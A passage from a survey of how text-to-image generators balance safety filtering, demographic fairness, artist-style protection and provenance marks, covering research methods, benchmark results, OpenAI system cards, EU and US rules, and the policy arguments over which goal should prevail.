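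Wang and colleagues report no test of a single model with both nudity erased and professions debiased, but their method suggests how to build one. A developer could debias the professions first, put their embeddings in $T_0$, and then erase nudity without disturbing those professions. As with UCE's preserve list, the protection covers only the wording on the list. Later fine-tuning could also disturb the professions unless the developer used $P$ to restrict that training too.

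*RespoDiff* keeps edits apart by storing them outside the model's weights. It learns a separate pair of vectors for each concept, such as "woman", "Asian" or "no nudity", and adds them to the most compressed layer of the denoising network. The first vector makes the network's prediction for a neutral prompt, "a person", match the original model's prediction for "a woman". The second pulls it back towards the original prediction for "a person", so the rest of the picture stays the same. For safety, the neutral prompt is "a scene" and training pushes the prediction away from violence and nudity.

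When generating an image, the program picks a gender or ethnicity at random and adds its vectors. For safety, it adds the vectors against violence and nudity together. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut the gender deviation from 0.68 to 0.14 and the ethnicity deviation from 0.56 to 0.16. The share of inappropriate images on I2P fell to 16%. The paper gives 27% for the original model, but that can't be right, because its results for the seven categories range from 34% to 51%. They average 41%, so the safety benefit is probably larger than the paper reports.

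The experiments never combine the fairness and safety vectors. The closest test combines the gender and ethnicity vectors. Adding both sets at normal strength worsened the gender deviation from 0.14 to 0.20, while ethnicity improved slightly from 0.16 to 0.14. Making the gender vectors 10% stronger and the ethnicity vectors 10% weaker brought gender back to 0.15 and ethnicity to 0.16. Vectors learned separately can interfere with each other, though in this case a small adjustment largely corrected the problem. Safety vectors may be harder to reconcile with gender vectors, because nudity and gender overlap in these models much more than gender balance and ethnic balance are likely to.

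It is also unclear how much the separation itself helps. The paper reports that its pair of vectors does better than a single shared one on every measure. But the shared version's three quality scores match, to the second decimal, those in another table for a model with only the first vector. One set was probably copied by mistake.

The main advantage is that a developer can remove or rescale a vector without retraining anything else. Each fairness concept takes 5,000 training steps and the safety concepts take 1,500. The vectors hardly slow generation. In a smaller test on a compact version of FLUX, where the vectors were added to the text representation instead, gender deviation fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

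### Limits instead of weights

Separating edits can't remove every conflict, and where one remains, the developer needs a rule for how much of each goal to accept. One option is to fix limits and look for the least damaging model that meets them. If $D$ is the damage to general quality, $U$ the share of unsafe images, $G$ the gap between the actual and the intended mix of people, and $S$ the similarity to protected artists' styles, the problem is

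$$\min_\theta D(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(\theta)\le u,\quad G(\theta)\le g,\quad S(\theta)\le s$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $u$, $g$ and $s$ are the limits. Most training methods use a weighted sum instead:

$$\min_\theta\; D(\theta)+\lambda_U U(\theta)+\lambda_G G(\theta)+\lambda_S S(\theta)$$

In the sum, a good result on one goal can offset a bad result on another. Suppose a developer has three candidate models and wants at most 2% unsafe images, a gap of at most 10 percentage points and a style similarity of at most 0.30.

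| Model | Damage | Unsafe images | Group gap | Style similarity | Meets all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4% | 14 points | 0.26 | No |
| B | 4 | 3.0% | 2 points | 0.26 | No |
| C | 5 | 1.9% | 9 points | 0.28 | Yes |

With weights of 2 for each percentage point of unsafe images, 0.5 for each point of the group gap and 10 for style similarity, the totals are 14.4 for A, 13.6 for B and 16.1 for C. B has the lowest total and is selected, but it produces too many unsafe images. Doubling the weight on unsafe images changes the totals to 15.2, 19.6 and 19.9, so A is selected instead, but its group gap is too large.

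C never has the lowest weighted total with any positive weights, because it is worse than the average of A and B on every measure, so either A or B always has a lower total. A search with fixed limits finds C immediately.

The developer could also send half of all requests to A and half to B. If both models lean towards the same gender, 1.7% of images would be unsafe and the gap would be 8 points, which meets the limits with less damage than C. This works only for limits on averages, so it would not help with a rule that no single image may copy an artist.

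*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) notes that most earlier work on constrained diffusion limits each image rather than an average over many images. A gap between groups has to be limited as an average, since no single image can be balanced, while style similarity can be limited either way. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a constraint at each step of Stable Diffusion's sampling, and gives avoiding copyright infringement as one use. Such a method could keep each image away from a protected style, but it couldn't balance the people across a thousand images without a running count of the groups shown.

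For averages, a common technique is to let the weights move during training. After each round, the program updates the weight on unsafe images by

$$\lambda_U \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_U+\eta\,(U-u)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight grows while the model exceeds the limit and shrinks once there is room to spare. The other weights change in the same way. This saves the developer from guessing the weights, but it can be expensive. In the versions by Khalafi and colleagues that the 2026 paper describes, the denoising network has to be retrained after every update. Moving weights also can't always find a model like C. With only the three candidates above, they would swing between A and B. Real training has many models in between, so the problem should be less stark.

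*Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's probabilities during generation, without retraining. It is designed to meet a target while staying as close as possible to what the model learned. The method works on sequences of tokens, so it is only an analogy for what image generators might do. No published experiment appears to have trained or steered an image generator under simultaneous limits on unsafe content, group balance and style.

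The tests in *RespoDiff* give a real example of a weighted trade-off. A weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second vector pulls pictures back towards the original model:

| $\lambda$ | Gender deviation | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 15.63 | 29.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 14.91 | 30.67 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 14.17 | 31.24 |

The paper uses 0.5 as a compromise. A developer with a limit of 0.20 on gender deviation would reject a value of 4, however good the pictures looked, and would then try values between 0.5 and 4 to find the best picture quality within that limit.

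Sometimes a single reward score can't capture what the developer wants, whatever weight it is given. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) notes that rewarding a model for matching its prompts also rewards it for producing unsafe images when the prompts are unsafe. The paper's method therefore makes the reward depend on the prompt, so that training favours a close match for safe prompts and steers away from harm for unsafe ones. A similar switch could help with diversification, because the right mix of people for "a doctor" is wrong for "a Viking".

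Limits may be impossible to meet together, and then someone has to decide which to relax. The conflict is at least visible in that case, whereas a weighted sum always produces a model and leaves the developer to notice what was given up. Limits also need more testing than they seem to. Model C's rate of 1.9% is so close to 2% that a test on 1,000 pictures couldn't distinguish it from a model over the limit. To be about 95% sure of staying below 2%, the developer would have to find no more than 12 unsafe pictures among the 1,000. The group gap needs equally careful testing, and under Hao and colleagues' proposal to limit gaps in filtering, much depends on the tolerance someone chooses.

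### Checking compatibility before training

Trying every combination of measures is expensive, so a quick way to rule out bad ones would be useful. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a set of questions called Def\Con. Given two protective measures and the order in which a developer applies them, it asks:

1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If they don't, go to question 3.
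2. Does the later measure change the whole model or all the data? If so, it will probably overwrite the earlier one, and the two conflict. If it changes only a few examples or nothing, they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier measure depend on a weakness of the model, as some ownership marks depend on memorised examples? If not, the two are compatible.
4. Does the later measure remove that weakness? If so, they conflict. Otherwise they are compatible.

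Def\Con correctly predicted seven of eight combinations with known results. Its one mistake was to expect a conflict between marked training data and private training, where Szyller and Asokan had found that the mark survived in weakened form. A simpler rule, which treats measures as compatible whenever they act at different stages, was right about four. Because five of the eight combinations were compatible, Duddu and colleagues averaged the success rates for compatible and conflicting combinations, which gives 90% for Def\Con and 40% for the simpler rule. They then tested 30 new combinations and got 86% and 36%.

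All these tests used image classifiers, one for types of clothing and one for whether a person is under 30. Duddu and colleagues also left out ten pairs in which both measures act during training, a gap that matters more for image generators. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten, but nobody checked those predictions. The untested group includes fine-tuning a model to erase nudity and then fine-tuning it to reduce bias.

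Def\Con's yes-or-no answer is also too coarse to describe the experiments by He and colleagues. Debiasing kept much of its effect after further training, but Def\Con would have classified the two steps as incompatible because part of the effect was lost.

In other cases, Def\Con would miss a conflict. If a model is debiased through its weights and its output is then filtered, the filter can block more pictures of women than of men and skew the mix again. Def\Con would not detect this, because it checks only whether a later change overwrites an earlier one and whether one measure removes a weakness that another needs. The filter acts at a different stage from the debiasing, so it overwrites nothing, and the debiasing doesn't rely on a weakness.

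For three or more measures, Def\Con checks each pair and, where several act at the same stage, tries different orders. This takes little work, but it can miss conflicts that appear only when more than two measures are combined. For example, an attention matrix can still work after a few erasures but fail after several hundred, even if any two of them are compatible. Def\Con seems most useful for provenance, where the questions about memorised marks apply well, and for flagging possible conflicts before real tests.

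An alternative is to build all the measures into one training objective, but Duddu and colleagues found that earlier work of this kind had struggled to combine more than two.

### Measuring several goals on one model

Limits and compatibility checks are only as good as the tests behind them, and most studies test one goal. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, scored 15 image generators on fairness, toxicity and privacy with 2,669 prompts. For fairness, they measure how far the mix of people is from equal shares of $n$ groups, using the entropy $H$:

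$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log n}$$

The result is 0 when all groups have equal shares and 1 when everyone belongs to one group. The toxicity and privacy scores are each the share of images that are safe. Privacy here includes intellectual property, public figures and identity documents, so its score partly covers whose work a model copies, but it barely covers artists' styles and does not cover watermarks.

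| Model | Gender imbalance | Ethnic imbalance | Safe images, toxicity | Safe images, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.286 | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| SDXL | 0.090 | 0.288 | 82.6% | 67.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.008 | 0.204 | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| PixArt-α | 0.168 | 0.833 | 50.1% | 35.6% |
| Show-o | 0.394 | 0.538 | 54.9% | 74.2% |

None of the 15 models scores best on every measure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has the best ethnic balance and the worst privacy score. Show-o has the best privacy score and the worst gender balance, equivalent to a split of about 85 to 15. (The paper's text lists SDXL as best on privacy, but its table contradicts this.) A company that chose a model on one measure alone could therefore get the worst model on another.

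These differences don't show that the goals compete. Across the 15 models, those with more safe images on the toxicity test tended to have slightly less ethnic imbalance. The correlation, about −0.4, could easily be due to chance with so few models. The models also differ in data, design and size, so we can't infer from this comparison how improving one of a model's scores would affect its others.

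The fairness scores may also make some models look fairer than they are. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores as almost perfectly balanced by gender, although other studies found strong gender bias in its pictures of occupations. If *T2ISafety* pools the people from all its prompts, opposite biases cancel out. The labels come from ImageGuard, a model that Li and colleagues trained for the purpose. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for fairness and 0.78 for toxicity, so small gaps between models mean little.

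Li and colleagues applied four safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reran the toxicity prompts. The share of safe images rose from 52.7% to 64.2% with ESD, 68.7% with SLD, 71.1% with UCE and 79.9% with MACE. The team did not run the fairness and privacy prompts on the edited models, so the results don't show whether the safety methods affected fairness or privacy. The benchmark is public and has fewer than 900 of these prompts, so running them would be one of the easiest useful experiments in this field.

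| Method | Conflict addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASG | One content restriction weakens another | Fewer harmful images on four prompt sets, and less benefit with better keywords; fairness not measured | 4.0 to 10.3 seconds per image with SLD, almost nothing with SAFREE |
| ACE | An edit damages concepts it should leave alone | Less damage than UCE after 1,000 erasures; erasure and debiasing tested separately | One quick calculation, but each protected concept leaves less room for edits |
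| RespoDiff | A correction for fairness or safety changes the rest of the picture | Good results on each goal separately; gender and ethnicity interfered until rescaled | 1,500 to 5,000 training steps per concept, little at generation |
| Fixed limits | Good results on one goal hide a failure on another | Sound in principle; no test with limits on all three goals in an image generator | Large test sets, and repeated training in some versions |
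| Def\Con | A later measure overwrites or disables an earlier one | Right on most pairs in image classifiers; pairs that both act during training not tested | A few questions and no training |
| Joint testing with T2ISafety | A test of one goal misses damage to another | 15 models scored, none best on everything; edited models tested only for toxicity | 2,669 prompts per version of a model |

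## How developers and lawmakers rank the goals

Technical methods can keep a model within limits, but people have to set those limits. They must decide how many harmless requests a filter may refuse for each unsafe picture it blocks, and how unevenly those refusals may be distributed. For commercial image generators, the developer makes most of these decisions, within the law. Developers rarely publish a ranking of their goals, but their safety reports show what they forbid, what they only measure and what they leave out.

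### Three system cards from OpenAI

OpenAI has published system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and safeguards, for several generations of its image generator. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) describes 4o image generation, which is part of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and the card for Images 2.5 that September. There was also a version 1.5 between 4o image generation and Images 2.0.

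| | 4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Erotic images, sexual deepfakes, extremist propaganda, encouragement of self-harm, instructions for weapons, some photorealistic gore | Sexual, violent and other violating images, deepfakes, dangerous biological instructions | Much the same, tested in nine categories that include hate, abuse and political images |
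| Demographic bias | 79% men and 67% white people in pictures of individuals | No figures | No figures |
| Living artists' styles | Refused | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Marks | C2PA metadata | C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark | C2PA metadata and SynthID |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.7% to 17.0%, depending on the test | No figure | No figure |
| Unsafe pictures shown in hostile tests | 2.5% to 2.9% | 0.8% to 0.9% | 1.1% to 1.4% |

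Content restriction has firm rules and published failure rates in all three cards, and the provenance marks have become stronger. Demographic balance never had a rule, though it was measured in 2025. Both 2026 cards omit that measurement, the artist rule and the rate of wrong refusals. OpenAI may still run these tests internally, but it no longer publishes the results.

The figures in the last row come from different tests, so they do not show a trend. Images 2.0 let through 1.64% on the prompts OpenAI used for Images 2.5, nearly twice the rate in the Images 2.0 system card.

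OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed some sensitive content, such as violence in fiction and hateful symbols in educational settings. OpenAI had tried to block all pictures of public figures in DALL·E, but in 2025 it dropped that blanket ban and let adult public figures opt out instead, partly because of the value of satire. The 2.5 card, by contrast, lists religious figures and religious satire in a catch-all category of things to guard against and doesn't explain which of these pictures break the rules.

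### The price of fewer unsafe pictures

Outsiders can estimate the drawbacks of a safeguard only from the 2025 card, because OpenAI ran its tests with filters on prompts and finished images, then again with the chat model also refusing requests.

| Test prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Harmless but refused, filters only | Harmless but refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
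| From human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| The violent, abusive or hateful ones among them | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| The erotic ones among them | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Written by machine | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

OpenAI launched with the chat refusals switched on. On the human testers' prompts, it accepted an 8.5 percentage point rise in wrong refusals in exchange for a 1.6 point drop in unsafe pictures.

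The trade-off looks different in everyday use, where most requests are harmless. Suppose that 1% of a million requests ask for forbidden content. The card doesn't give the denominators for the rates in the last row, but if they are shares of the forbidden and permitted requests respectively, the chat refusals would stop 30 unsafe pictures and block about 3,000 harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on what the 30 pictures would have shown and who made the 3,000 requests. The card doesn't break down wrong refusals by the group a prompt mentions.

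Every safety test in the 2026 cards uses prompts designed to provoke a violation, so none measures how often the system refuses harmless requests.

OpenAI does not aim only to block more prompts. The larger 2.5 model answered 77.0% of the hostile prompts with a harmless picture, up from 75.2% for Images 2.0, and blocked fewer of them. Both changes were statistically significant, but the drop in unsafe pictures was not. Some categories are also very small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, and zero failures in 39 tries is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

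Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode trained to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture. Before any filtering, 6.7% of the pictures made in this mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The mode may ease the conflict between safety and avoiding refusals, but users can get a different picture from the one they requested. OpenAI does not report testing whether the change affects the gender or ethnicity of the people shown.

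### Bias measured without a target

For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", 79% of the people 4o drew were men, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3, and 67% were white, compared with 90%. Pictures of groups were more balanced, with 56% men and 64% white people.

Individual prompts usually produce a more lopsided gender split than the 79–21 total. OpenAI repeated each prompt 20 times, and 54% of the prompts about one person produced only one gender. The card also reports an average entropy of 0.27, where 1 is an even split. The 79–21 total has an entropy of 0.74, so the typical prompt must be much more lopsided, with some prompts giving mostly women and others mostly men.

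The results also depend on the choice of prompts. According to OpenAI's 2023 system card, DALL·E 3 overrepresented women by default, but 86% of the people it drew here were men.

OpenAI said that it wanted more variety but that no single balance was correct. It set no minimum, so the figures can show that 4o improved on DALL·E 3 but not whether it was good enough to release. OpenAI also tested for the opposite error, such as changing the ethnicity of the American founding fathers. 4o matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. If a user names an ethnicity or gender, OpenAI expects the model to follow the request even where that makes the picture historically wrong. For depictions of people, OpenAI therefore ranks the user's request first and historical accuracy second, and seeks variety only in what those two leave open.

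Google's explanation of the Gemini episode implies a similar ranking, since the company wanted variety by default but accurate answers to specific requests. The two companies' products seem to differ more in how often they return a picture, since Google's returned one much less reliably in tests by Dai and colleagues. Those tests can't replace the companies' own figures on wrong refusals, because not every missing picture was a refusal.

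### The rule on living artists

In March 2025 OpenAI made its image model refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. It called this a conservative approach while it learned how artists and other creative people used the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* quotes the company as permitting "broader studio styles". In the outlet's tests, requests for the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, sometimes produced a picture and sometimes a copyright warning.

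Refusing a request doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the damage that erasing Monet's style does to the model's ability to imitate Pissarro. But refusal works only when the system recognises the request, and a prompt that describes the style without naming the artist may get through.

The distinction between living individuals and studios is simple but harder to justify, because living people may have created the studio's style. The rule also doesn't protect a dead artist's heirs. OpenAI does not seem to have said in 2026 whether the rule still applies, and its absence from the newer cards doesn't show whether OpenAI has dropped it.

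### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban to the Act. The ban covers both general image generators and apps made for undressing people, but on different terms.

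Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new articles. A company may not put a system on the market if making such pictures is its intended purpose. This is a fixed rule, and no filter can rescue an app sold to undress people without their consent. A general image generator breaks the law only if two things are true:

- Such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.
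- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against them.

The second case is a balancing test, even for child sexual abuse material. According to the amendment's recitals, which explain its purpose, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

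The rule on intimate pictures covers only realistic images of identifiable people that show sexual activity or intimate parts, such as the genitals or exposed female breasts. It excludes cartoons and nudes of people who don't exist. A developer who erases nudity from a model's weights therefore goes much further than the law requires. Many nudity tests also count body parts the rule doesn't cover, such as feet and armpits, so their results are a poor measure of compliance.

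The recitals suggest safeguards including data cleaning, refusal training and filters, and leave the choice to the developer. These methods differ greatly in which people they remove from the generated images, but neither the conditions for the ban nor this list requires a developer to compare the effects on different groups.

Equality is nonetheless part of the ban's justification. The recitals describe non-consensual intimate material as violence "in particular" against women, and cite the articles on non-discrimination and equality between women and men in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They also describe the ban's interference with free expression as proportionate because the ban is closely tailored. Lawmakers settled some of the trade-offs themselves, and the rest depend on how "reasonable and adequate" is interpreted.

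Those words are hardest to apply to models with downloadable weights. The recitals take account of how a developer releases a system, including open-source releases, but don't define a "significant" modification. Training a model to draw one dog from four photographs can restore some of its ability to draw nudity, and it is unclear whether this training would count. The Commission's guidelines may help. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that a consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027.

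For large companies, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban's early effect looks limited. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

The amendment lets more developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't oblige anyone to produce balanced pictures. The Act already gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to other AI systems and models, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and calls bias correction a substantial public interest. The permission could help a developer who wants to check the training photographs of real people.

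### The EU marking duty

The AI Act also requires providers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format. Jarovsky explains that systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Newer systems have no grace period. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

Marking is mandatory, with exceptions such as tools that only assist with standard editing. The standard for the mark is more flexible. The mark must work reliably, withstand changes to the file and be compatible with other systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Cost and the state of the art also count. The article sets no maximum error rate, overall or for particular groups of people. It also does not protect artists whose style a model imitates, because a properly marked imitation complies.

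By adding a watermark to its metadata, OpenAI has moved in the direction of this duty.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* set rules for the AI that US agencies buy. Its complaints are mainly about image generators, including one that changed the race or sex of Vikings and the Pope, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. But its binding rules cover only large language models, which it defines by their ability to produce natural-language responses.

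A standalone model such as Stable Diffusion falls outside that definition. The status of a product like ChatGPT is less clear, because 4o image generation is part of a model that also writes text. If an agency buys such a model, the order's principles might apply to its images too.

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), in December 2025. CDO Magazine quotes it as telling agencies to consider certain factors when deciding whether to apply the requirements to other kinds of model, which leaves image models to each agency's judgment. Briefly's *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* goes further, saying that agencies should also use the guidance for image and voice tools. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*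 says agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies.

The order has two principles. The first requires truthful answers and gives priority to historical accuracy. Historical accuracy can guide an image of Vikings, but a prompt for "a doctor" has no historically accurate gender. The second forbids developers from intentionally building in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order counts the manipulation of racial or sexual representation as part of the ideology it opposes, so a developer who adds "female" to prompts without disclosing it would be at risk of violating the second principle if the rules applied. A developer who publishes the instruction might comply, because the order lets vendors meet that principle by disclosing system prompts or evaluations.

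The order formally sets fixed conditions for buying language models, but it directs the budget office to allow for technical limits and give vendors latitude. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A company can satisfy both this order and EU law, because EU law permits work on bias but does not require balanced pictures.

The order came after OpenAI's 2025 card, which had bias tables, and before the 2026 cards, which did not. Nothing in the cards links the order to the tables' absence, and AI companies already faced pressure to be "less woke" in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

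### Which goal should prevail

Some people would rank preventing serious harm strictly first, so that a developer would compare systems on fairness or creative freedom only if they prevented that harm equally well. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* comes close to this view by calling for a ban on AI that can be used to create sexual deepfakes, which could include general-purpose image tools. The harm is grave, can last for years and falls on people who never chose to use the tool, whereas a user whose request is refused only goes without a picture. Some victims are children. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, points out that these tools can alter existing pictures of real children.

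No useful image generator reaches zero risk, so under strict priority the first goal always outranks the others. Developers would have to add any refusal rule that stops even one more unsafe picture, however many harmless requests it blocks. They would also have to choose an edit like SalUn's, which left almost no women in pictures of people at work, over a gentler edit that left slightly more nudity. Supporters can avoid this by naming a few grave harms and accepting a low level of risk for each. That policy is sensible, but it replaces strict priority with a fixed limit, and somebody has to weigh the other goals to set that limit.

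A second view makes equal treatment a limit on every safeguard. A filter may block any amount of content, provided the difference in burden between groups stays within a set tolerance, much as Hao and colleagues proposed. Filters often burden people other than those they protect, and a refusal can itself be insulting. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, writes that OpenAI's model used to refuse requests such as making someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that the attribute was offensive. The US order's complaint about pictures of white people rests on the same principle.

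But "every safeguard" includes those against the worst harms. OpenAI's 2025 card describes a classifier that looks for children in uploaded photographs. At launch, users could not edit photographs of children. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as children, and it correctly identified 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults. The card has no results by ethnicity. Suppose the classifier mistook adults of one ethnic group for children twice as often as others. A strict limit on such differences would force OpenAI to miss more children, to misjudge more adults in the other groups, or to switch the classifier off until it had a better one. Most people would probably keep it running while OpenAI worked on the errors, putting child protection ahead of equal treatment in the meantime.

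Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argues for deferring more to what the user requests. In Jang's view, employees of AI companies should not decide what others may create, and companies more easily notice the harm a picture might do than the jokes, lessons and inventions that a filter blocks. Jang still supports refusing requests that risk real-world harm and setting stricter rules for minors.

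Most of the argument about fairness, however, concerns prompts that don't specify the trait in dispute. Someone who types "a doctor" has not asked for a man. If the developer leaves the model alone, it follows the patterns in its training data, and the user repeatedly gets the same gender without having chosen it. Asking the user each time would solve this but make the product tedious, and personal settings help only those who find them.

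The user also does not speak for the person in the picture. Within weeks of the 4o launch, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) objected that a more powerful and less censored tool made deepfakes a greater danger, and described a flood of pictures of public figures. OpenAI's answer was the opt-out list, but UTS observed that politicians had either chosen not to use it or did not know it existed.
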